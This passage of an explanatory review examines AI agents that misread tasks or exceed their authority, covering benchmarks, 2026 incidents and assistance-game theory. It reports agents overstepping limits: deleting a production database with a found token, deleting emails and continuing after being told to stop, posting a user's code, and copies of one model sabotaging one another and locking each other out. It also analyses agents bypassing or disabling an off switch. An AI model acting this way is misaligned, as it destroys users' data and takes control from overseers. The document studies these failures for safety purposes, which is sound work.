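| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

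DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations because it acted more often than the others. It was no more careless when it acted, since 56% of its actions crossed a boundary, about the lowest share of any. A company that chose its agent by the number of tasks completed correctly would pick DeepSeek-v4 and also get the most damage.

The 55.8–67.8% of runs reported in the paper's abstract as violating at least one boundary counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27–46%. Neither range predicts how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because three quarters of the prompts were deliberately written without fully specifying the target. Real operators also know things about their systems that are missing from the containers, and many approve risky commands themselves.

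The results also can't show what happens as models improve. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and the three models come from different developers, so they don't form a series from weaker to stronger.

#### Shared systems

Agents exceeded the scope most often on tasks involving infrastructure and monitoring (77.2% of runs) and deployment and web traffic (59.8%). On the other seven kinds of task, the rate was between 14.4% and 37.6%.

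Ji and colleagues attribute this to how the systems work. Deleting an old file changes only that file, but routing rules, alerts and storage quotas often cover many services at once, so an agent trying to silence one alert may edit a rule that controls several. They treat the 77.2% as a trend rather than a precise estimate because they had few infrastructure tasks. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it means the same vague instruction becomes more dangerous when someone moves the agent from a project folder to the company's servers.

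### Exceeding authority

Stronger models might be better at judging what they are authorised to do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, tested four newer models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. They collected 44 reported cases of agents doing something their users hadn't authorised and expanded them into 286 tasks, specifying for each what counts as finishing it and which actions would exceed the agent's authority.

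In one task, the agent has to diagnose a coding error and may consult an online forum. One agent exceeded its authority by posting the user's sensitive code on the forum, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

The researchers ran each model at two levels of reasoning effort in three scaffolds, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and scaffold. A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

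The researchers overstate their result when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from situations that had already led agents astray, and they left the unauthorised action technically possible in every task, where a real system might block it. On the other hand, the score may miss some oversteps, because it counts only those the researchers had listed in advance, and the five-minute limit on tasks may give agents less chance to overstep.

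#### Ability and restraint

Combinations that completed more tasks were neither more nor less likely to overstep. This is limited evidence about capability, because three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, which leaves little variation to compare. But two of those three, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, had the lowest and highest rates of overstepping, so models that are about equally good at finishing these tasks can differ a lot in restraint. More reasoning barely changed the average rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

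The models also adjusted little to the stakes. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be chance. Small models behaved similarly in UnderspecBench, so the problem probably isn't limited to them. An agent that oversteps about as often in either case relies on other people to keep it away from tasks where it could do harm.

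Overstepping is a misreading only if the agent wrongly believes it has permission. Zhang and colleagues judged the agents' actions, not their beliefs. In another experiment, reported in *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, harmless requests with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. It exceeded the scope in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Since the agent respected limits when told about them, most of these oversteps look like wrong guesses about scope. But agents in real use have also broken limits that their users stated clearly.

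### Four incidents from 2026

Reports of agents destroying people's data became common in 2026. Four of the best-known cases had different causes, though they look alike, and none was clearly caused by a misread task.

#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what happened on 24 April. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

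To do that, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups on the same volume. The most recent other backup was three months old.

The token had the widest access Railway offers. Crane says narrower tokens didn't exist. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says they did, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the programming interface deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action, and Railway has since added that delay to the interface. PocketOS got its data back two days later, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company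 Database*.

The main cause was a false premise. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That account may not be reliable, but nothing suggests that the agent misunderstood the purpose of the task. Correcting the guess would probably have saved the live database, but the agent would still have been planning to delete a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, despite a rule against unrequested destructive actions.

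Both the model and its access contributed to the damage. When a credential didn't match, the model persisted and found a token in another file, whereas a weaker agent might have given up and reported the problem. But if the deletion had gone through the dashboard, Crane could have reversed it that afternoon.

#### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how, in February, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it started deleting emails.

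The real inbox was much larger, so the scaffold had to shorten the accumulated text, and the rule about waiting was probably lost when it did. The agent had behaved correctly while the rule was still there, so it hadn't misread the task at the start. When Yue asked later, the agent said it remembered the rule, but her question had just brought the rule up again.

Yue told the agent to stop, but it kept going. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on. That delay is $t$ in the formula. A working stop button on her phone would have saved emails no matter how badly the agent had behaved.

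#### The 48,000 files

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer has since removed the post, and nobody has independently confirmed the story. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to change only a copy and not touch the original.

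The reported explanation involves junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. If a copied project contains a junction to the original, a program that deletes the copy and treats the junction as an ordinary folder will follow it and delete the original files too. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the loss to a clean-up script that the agent wrote, which failed to recognise junctions.

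If this is right, the agent understood the task but made an error in carrying it out. The error would be a tool fault if the script had come with Claude Code, but the agent wrote the script itself. The error came from a false assumption about what the copy contained.

The script went through about 470 files per second, too fast for anyone to step in. It also damaged the local Git history, which a developer would normally use to recover lost work. The history was of little use as a backup because the agent could reach it too.

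#### The law professor's notes

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. Baude recovered them through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files.

As Cross notes, nobody has published which model or interface Baude used, so a misread instruction, faulty file-handling software or overly broad permissions could each explain the deletion. A misreading seems the least likely, since it is hard to see how "renumber the pages" could mean deleting a different course document. The agent apologised for its "own carelessness", but it would probably have apologised in much the same way for a software fault.

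The damage was small because Dropbox kept its copies where Claude couldn't delete them, which had nothing to do with how capable the model was.

### Agents that suspected sabotage

In the incidents above, each agent worked alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August experiment in which a wrong belief about other agents made things worse. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models.

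Each agent saw its work disappear as the others replaced it. All of them quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them and started to defend their own work and sabotage the others'. They shut down one another's programs, automated the attacks to repeat, disguised their own code as a rival's, and locked one another out of the machine.

Each agent understood its own assignment but wrongly believed that the others meant to interfere, when they were following equally legitimate instructions. This belief turned persistence that would normally be useful into escalation, because each agent treated the others' work as an obstacle to overcome.

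More recent models generally ended the conflict better. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, often after the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted. Most runs of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

But the stronger models also often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and that they can take forceful action sooner. Anthropic didn't measure the total damage, so it is unclear whether the harm added by acting faster outweighed the harm avoided by being willing to undo it. A truce also helps only if the agents can still reverse what they did, which they couldn't if one of them had deleted the only copy of something.

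The same research also found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents that shared a queue for computing jobs but couldn't communicate flooded it. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. If a company runs many copies of an agent and one misreads a task, most of the others may therefore misread it too, and the damage adds up even if each copy has narrow permissions.

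### Why incident reports can't compare models

Crane points out that PocketOS was using the most capable model on sale, and a few years ago no agent could have found a token and deleted a company's database in seconds. The incidents show that a capable agent can do this much harm, but they can't show whether it does more harm per task than a weaker one would, for several reasons.

Incident counts usually don't include the number of tasks attempted. Suppose people give an older model a million tasks and report five serious incidents, then give a newer model 20 million tasks and report 40. Incidents have risen eightfold, but the risk per task has fallen by 60%. Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises are a rare case with a known total. According to LinkTek's *When AI Agents Follow Instructions Too Well* (2026), Anthropic's July review found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of 141,006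 runs, or about one in 23,500. That figure covers only one kind of test and doesn't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

People also give stronger models more access. Railway's interface would have accepted the PocketOS token from any agent, so we can't infer much about Opus 4.6 from the size of the loss. Nobody knows what a weaker model would have done with the same token, so we can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of access.

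Sometimes it isn't clear which model caused the harm, so people can blame the wrong one. In August, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that before the deletion command, Anthropic's safety system had switched from the model the developer chose to Opus 4.8, a less capable one.

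The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. An agent that deletes an alignment director's email is more newsworthy than one that deletes a stranger's. Companies that search their own records and publish the results will appear to have more incidents than those that don't. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* describes one such disclosure, Anthropic's report that Claude had taken unwanted actions on government websites. Misreadings that produce a plausible wrong answer, such as a list of the wrong churned users, hardly ever reach the news because nobody notices them.

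Early reports can be wrong about the extent of the damage. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but the company had them back two days later.

A fair comparison would give weaker and stronger models the same tasks with the same permissions and measure what each run destroyed. Anthropic's restarted coding sessions come close, although they use simulated actions and only sessions that had already gone wrong. UnderspecBench measures side effects automatically, so researchers could run it on successive models from one developer. They would also need to weight each violation by the damage it caused, because the benchmark counts deleting a stale file the same as deleting a live database.

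## Asking, stating assumptions and revising the objective

Developers can reduce misreadings without waiting for more capable models. They can train or instruct an existing agent to ask before it acts, or to state its assumption where the user will see it. If this works well enough, total damage could fall even as agents become able to do more harm with each misreading.

### When a question is worth its cost

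Let $q$ now be the chance that the agent's default reading is wrong, $L$ the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and $k$ the cost of a question that settles the matter. Going ahead has an expected cost of $qL$, and asking costs $k$, so the agent should ask when

$$qL > k$$

Suppose answering an agent's question takes someone five minutes. If a wrong list of churned users would take an hour to redo, the agent should ask when the chance that it has misunderstood the task is above about 8%. If wrongly deleting the accounts would take a hundred hours to fix, the threshold is about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

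A stronger agent can have more reason to ask than a weaker one. If $q$ falls from 10% to 1% but people give the agent work where a mistake wastes 20 hours instead of one, $qL$ doubles from 6 minutes to 12. The rule requires agents to pay attention to the stakes, which the agents in UnderspecBench hardly did.

The agent can also state its assumption and carry on. Suppose $q$ is 5%, the user needs 15 seconds to read the assumption, and users catch 80% of wrong ones in time. Ignoring the effort of redoing the work, the expected costs are:

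| Loss from a wrong reading | Go ahead silently | State the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 minutes | 51 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 100 hours | 5 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |

With these invented numbers, the agent does best to state its assumption when it makes the list and to ask before it deletes the accounts. The numbers assume that the user reads the stated assumption before any harm occurs. If the agent mentions its definition of "churned" only after deleting the accounts, the user can diagnose the mistake more easily but can no longer prevent it.

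### What breaks the rule

The agent has to estimate $q$ itself, and its estimate may be far too low. For example, a wrong reading might waste a hundred hours of work. If the true chance of a wrong reading is 5% but the agent puts it at 0.05%, the agent will expect to lose only three minutes on average and will go ahead, although the real expected loss is five hours.

The user's answer may also not help. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, while asking when they need to arrive could settle the choice. If a question has only a 50% chance of leading the agent to the right reading, the threshold for asking doubles.

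The cost $k$ can be much larger than the time needed to type a reply. The person may lose track of their own work, or be asleep, in which case the agent waits until morning. Asking several questions at once usually costs less than interrupting several times, which favours asking everything at the start. But HiL-Bench showed that many gaps become visible only after work begins.

Agents also have trouble using answers that arrive late. *SWE-Clar* (2026) had coding agents build new software for a simulated client whose requirements were incomplete. In one version, the agent inspected the client's materials, asked its questions and then wrote the code without further contact. In the other, it could keep asking while it coded. One model passed 30 tasks only when it asked first and 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. This is compatible with the HiL-Bench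 result, because the agents that asked first had already looked at the materials. The two results suggest that an agent should explore, ask, and only then build. If it learns something new later, it should revise its record of the requirements as well as its next piece of code.

### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic, in a blog post about the study, gives the figures for the most complex tasks as 16.4% of turns with a question and 7.1% with an interruption. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

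Only some of these stops were about the meaning of a request. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify something vague or incomplete. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), so the agent probably often failed to ask for something it needed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself classified the reasons.

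Clarifying questions are much rarer in independent data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

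The 3% covers all tasks and the 16.4% only the hardest, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The two groups of users also differ. But Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent more often than it asked them questions, the opposite of what Anthropic found.

Asking in 3% of turns might be enough if most requests are clear, and much of the pushback concerns faulty code. It is more worrying that the rate hardly changed with the agent's share of the code. Claude Code asked about as rarely when developers left it virtually all the code, and presumably most of the decisions, as when they wrote all the code themselves. In the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, work entirely unrelated to the request was among the most common failures.

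Agents can ask more questions without constantly interrupting their users. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface appear to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would take more than 99% of its actions without pausing.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, could teach a model when to ask questions. They trained the open model Qwen3 32B separately on HiL-Bench's database and software tasks, using 120 tasks of each kind for training and another 30 for testing. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had uncovered.

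Under this reward, in a task with four blockers, a question that uncovers a new one earns 0.3 plus 0.25, and a useless question loses 0.1. Asking therefore increases the expected reward whenever the chance of uncovering a new blocker is above about 15%. This threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would spoil a chart or destroy a live database, so a model trained on this reward learns to notice gaps but not to consider $L$.

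On the held-out tasks, the trained model's questions were better targeted and resolved more blockers, for both database and software tasks. The model also passed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on passing. Training on one kind of task improved the model's questions on the other, though by less than training on that other kind did.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. The transfer results support this, but every task contained several blockers and the same kind of simulated colleague, so the model may partly have learned that asking a few questions helps in this format. The test sets were also small, so each task accounted for 3.3 percentage points of the pass rate.

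#### Measuring what a question is worth

CLEAT measures whether a question improves the outcome, which HiL-Bench's reward only assumes. Starting from the same point in a conversation, the researchers run some continuations in which the agent first asks a particular question and others in which it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in average score:

$$\hat{g} = \bar{U}_{\text{ask}} - \bar{U}_{\text{proceed}}$$

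This effectively compares $qL$ with $k$ without estimating them separately, provided the score includes a penalty for asking. The agent and a small controller are both trained on the results. The controller learns to predict the value of each possible question and, when the agent is in use, asks the one with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It beat the best alternative by up to 13.2 percentage points on a travel task and 6.5 points on judging whether a request was underspecified. The agent still outperformed the original model when the researchers removed the controller, so the training had improved the agent itself.

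Asking by a cruder rule can make results worse. CLAM, an older method that asks for clarification when a score passes a threshold, raised the same model's result on the travel task from 27% to 46% but lowered its result on another task from 49% to 20%.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the value of a question changes as the agent learns. A better agent may gain less from an answer because it could have worked the answer out itself, or more because it makes better use of the answer. In all six comparisons, updating the controller during training gave better average results than freezing it. A rule for asking questions that suits one model may therefore need retuning for its successor.

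CLEAT's users were simulated, a fixed program supplied the possible questions, and the model was far weaker than those people use for serious work. *CONTRA* (2026) provides some evidence that selective asking also helps stronger models. It looks for questions whose answers would change how a program behaves, and filters out the rest. In tests with agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a limit of five questions, it beat three other methods at asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

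### The errors of asking and the errors of assuming

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted the mistakes each approach produces. They gave a simulated user a fixed list of preferences that together left only one possible reading of an ambiguous request. The user corrected the model's wrong assumptions and answered its relevant questions. The requests came from AmbigQA (general-knowledge questions), Ambrosia (database queries) and nvBench 2.0 (charts).

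The table shows the average number of errors per conversation for GPT-5.4 with no guidance, with an instruction to ask whenever it detects ambiguity, and with a tuned prompt. The count of irrelevant questions gives less weight to those asked early.

| Test | Guidance | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Conversations with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
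| AmbigQA | None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 32% |
| AmbigQA | Always ask | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 25% |
| AmbigQA | Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39% |
| Ambrosia | None | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.84 | 36% |
| Ambrosia | Always ask | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 3.33 | 17% |
| Ambrosia | Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 45% |
| nvBench 2.0 | None | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 20% |
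| nvBench 2.0 | Always ask | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 30% |
| nvBench 2.0 | Tuned prompt | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 32% |

When not told to ask, the model assumed the more prominent meaning, such as the United States rather than the United Kingdom or a film rather than a radio programme. When told to ask, it asked about points the user had already settled, and about whether the user wanted a sum, an average or a count when the request already implied the answer.

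Dutta and colleagues wrote the tuned prompt by having a coding agent review 600 conversations, look for recurring mistakes and add instructions to prevent them. This prompt gave the highest share of error-free conversations on all three tests, with no change to the model, but most conversations still contained at least one error.

They also tried having the model generate eight samples and ask the user a question only if the samples disagreed enough about what the user meant. This barely changed the number of wrong assumptions, as one would expect if the model often settles on the same wrong reading every time.

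The tuned prompt looks best if every error counts equally, but it may not be the best choice under the rule for asking. On AmbigQA, always asking prevented about half a wrong assumption per conversation and added 2.3 turns, or roughly four turns for each wrong assumption prevented. If a turn takes the user five minutes, always asking is worthwhile once a wrong assumption wastes more than about 22 minutes. By the same calculation, the break-even point is about 14 minutes for database queries and under 6 for charts. The agent in the middle row would be the right one to handle deletions, unless the user became so tired of its questions that they stopped reading them.

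### Staying uncertain about the objective

An older theoretical proposal is to build uncertainty about what the human wants into the agent's objective, which gives the agent a reason to ask without a separate rule. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows, so both do better when the robot learns them and the human helps by teaching. Researchers now usually call these assistance games.

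In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.51, so the human prefers paperclips very slightly. The most valuable thing the human can make alone is two paperclips, worth 1.02. If the human makes them, a robot that assumes the human simply chose the most valuable option learns only that $\theta$ is above one half. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its best guess is 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, and the robot understands this to mean that the human is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in their own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement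 learning infers preferences by watching someone act as if alone, so it doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to correction. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the user wants a batch of accounts deleted. If it is right, the deletion saves an hour, and if it is wrong, the deletion costs five. The expected values in hours are:

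$$\begin{aligned}
\text{delete at once:}\quad & 0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4\\
\text{switch off:}\quad & 0\\
\text{propose and wait:}\quad & 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9
\end{aligned}$$

Waiting is best because the user will stop the deletion if it is wrong. The gain over deleting at once is half an hour, which equals $qL$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly and waiting itself causes no loss, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

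The result weakens when users make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $0.9 - 1.4e$, and the agent should still wait unless the user is wrong more than 36% of the time. But an agent that is 99% sure should bypass any user who is wrong more than about 5% of the time. Sometimes we want the agent to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But if the agent is wrong to be 99% sure, the same reasoning leads it to ignore a user who is right.

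The researchers acknowledge that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. They also note that, in their model, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only through the off switch. A robot with another way to learn them might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the guarantee fails when it is most needed, because it assumes that the programmers described the possible preferences correctly.

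In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the human has. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the system values the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and learning more about the human doesn't help, because the risky action looks better to the system under either preference. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of all cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

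A shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the system uses the same faulty values to make that decision. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it does something else. The average is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Hard-coding obedience still fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the button works.

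A misreading can have the same structure without any programming error. If an agent never considers that "churned" might mean a lapsed contract, its $q$ for that possibility is zero, and it will not ask, however large the potential loss.

#### Replies to the objection

Milli and colleagues defend some disobedience because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their result as showing that an agent with a good model of those preferences can do better than one that obeys literally. This doesn't answer Carey, whose example concerns an agent with a bad model, and an agent may be unable to tell whether its model is good or bad.

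Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, offer a more direct reply for one kind of wrong model. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. With the structure partly built, someone who wants shape A must put the next block on the side, while someone who wants shape B can put it on the side or on top. If the person puts it on the side, a robot that reads the action literally raises its belief in A from $b$ to

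$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ starts below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot builds B. A person who wants A has no move that would correct this.

A robot that treats actions as communication would instead infer that a block on the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have put it on top, a move that fits only B. Lazarski and Fisac show that such a robot can be corrected in one step even if it starts out strongly believing in the wrong goal. They prove this only for a special class of games, in which each goal can be matched with a distinct action. The robot must also give A some probability from the start, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The approach therefore helps with an overconfident agent but not with one that never considered the correct goal.

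*AssistanceZero* (2025) showed that a system can learn to play a fairly complex assistance game, helping a person build in Minecraft without being told the goal. But the system still needed an accurate model of how people respond, which is a practical limit because people differ more than a model trained on one building game is likely to capture. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that assistance games assume people have a fixed set of preferences to discover. This objection matters less for a request about churned users than for questions about what a whole society should want.

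Others would rather not rely on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate safety objectives that always take priority over the task. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests rewarding deference during training. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a modest safeguard of this kind, since it protects the data whatever the agent believes. The delay and the module both still depend on someone noticing a problem.

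## The argument that a misunderstood objective could lead to catastrophe

PocketOS recovered its database two days after an agent deleted it, but some researchers argue that a much more powerful system pursuing the wrong objective could cause irreversible harm, even human extinction. Their argument is far older than language models. In most versions, a person states the wrong goal, or a machine knows what people meant but has no reason to act on it. Only part of the argument applies to an agent that honestly misunderstands a request.

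### From the sorcerer's apprentice to King Midas

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) warned that a machine may finish its task long before its owners understand what it is doing. A checkers program of the time could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. People need to find out in time that such a machine needs stopping, as well as be able to stop it. Wiener compared the lack of this feedback to ataxia, in which patients with healthy muscles can't stand because they no longer sense where their limbs are.

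In one of Wiener's examples, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt after learning six months too late that production should have stopped. In a much worse example, a machine learns from war games when to press the button in a real war. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while destroying the country. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt should first check that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

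In both examples, people chose the goal badly and the machine pursued it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) goes further by imagining a device that understands nothing, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user wants to get their mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user sets it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

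Each patch to the wish excludes only a disaster the user has thought of. The user wants their mother alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and would accept the death of the family dog to save her but not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. In a note added in 2024, he says the essay is about how much information a machine's goals would have to contain, not about whether a superintelligent machine could understand people.

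In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a related failure "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to the book, explains it as a system doing what people asked in a destructive way they didn't foresee. A system told to make people smile might work directly on their facial muscles. If its programmers forbid that, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, it might put electrodes in everyone's pleasure centres. Bostrom allows that the system may know nobody meant this, but it goes ahead because its final goal is whatever the programmers' code specifies.

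The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who set out his version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), compares the problem to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine optimises it. Outside artificial settings such as board games, people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly, so he thinks a competent enough machine would be sufficient to cause a catastrophe. He would rather build machines that stay uncertain about what people want, which is the idea behind assistance games.

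The table shows who makes the mistake in each version and whether an explanation of the intended goal would help.

| Case | Who makes the mistake | Would an explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's bottle factory | The owner, who asks for maximum output | Only if the owner realises in time and can reprogram the machine |
| Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump | The user, who leaves out nearly everything that matters | No, because the device doesn't understand language |
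| Bostrom's smile machine | The programmers, whose code doesn't capture what they meant | No, because the machine may already know |
| Russell's standard model | The people who define the objective | No, because the machine doesn't treat explanations as evidence about its objective |
| An agent that misreads "churned" | The agent, perhaps after a vague request | Yes, if it comes in time |

Only the case in the last row is clearly a misreading of the task. The older cases are still relevant, because an agent that misunderstands its task also works towards something nobody wanted. But they assume that explaining what was meant wouldn't change the machine's behaviour, and it might if the agent has made an honest mistake.

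### The argument in four premises

Applied to misreadings, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system misreads a consequential objective.
2. It is able to achieve the objective as it has understood it.
3. Achieving that objective is far worse than the outcome people intended.
4. Nobody corrects the system before the harm becomes irreversible.

All four have to hold in the same case. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the first holds for a given task, $p_2$ the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. The chance of catastrophe from one task is then

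$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

With invented values of 1%, 50%, 1% and 1%, $P$ is one in two million. If people delegate 10,000 such tasks and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.5%. If they delegate a million, it is 39%. Nobody has good estimates of the real values, but the example shows that a catastrophe can be a serious risk even if it requires a chain of unlikely steps, provided people delegate enough tasks.

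### Whether an intelligent system would misunderstand

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), finds it absurd that the argument requires a system brilliant enough to rewire people's brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through simple misunderstandings. He regards working out what a speaker means as part of intelligence. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore similarly argued that a machine would never have become powerful if it thought "maximize human pleasure" meant putting everyone on a dopamine drip, because it would be just as confused about everything else.

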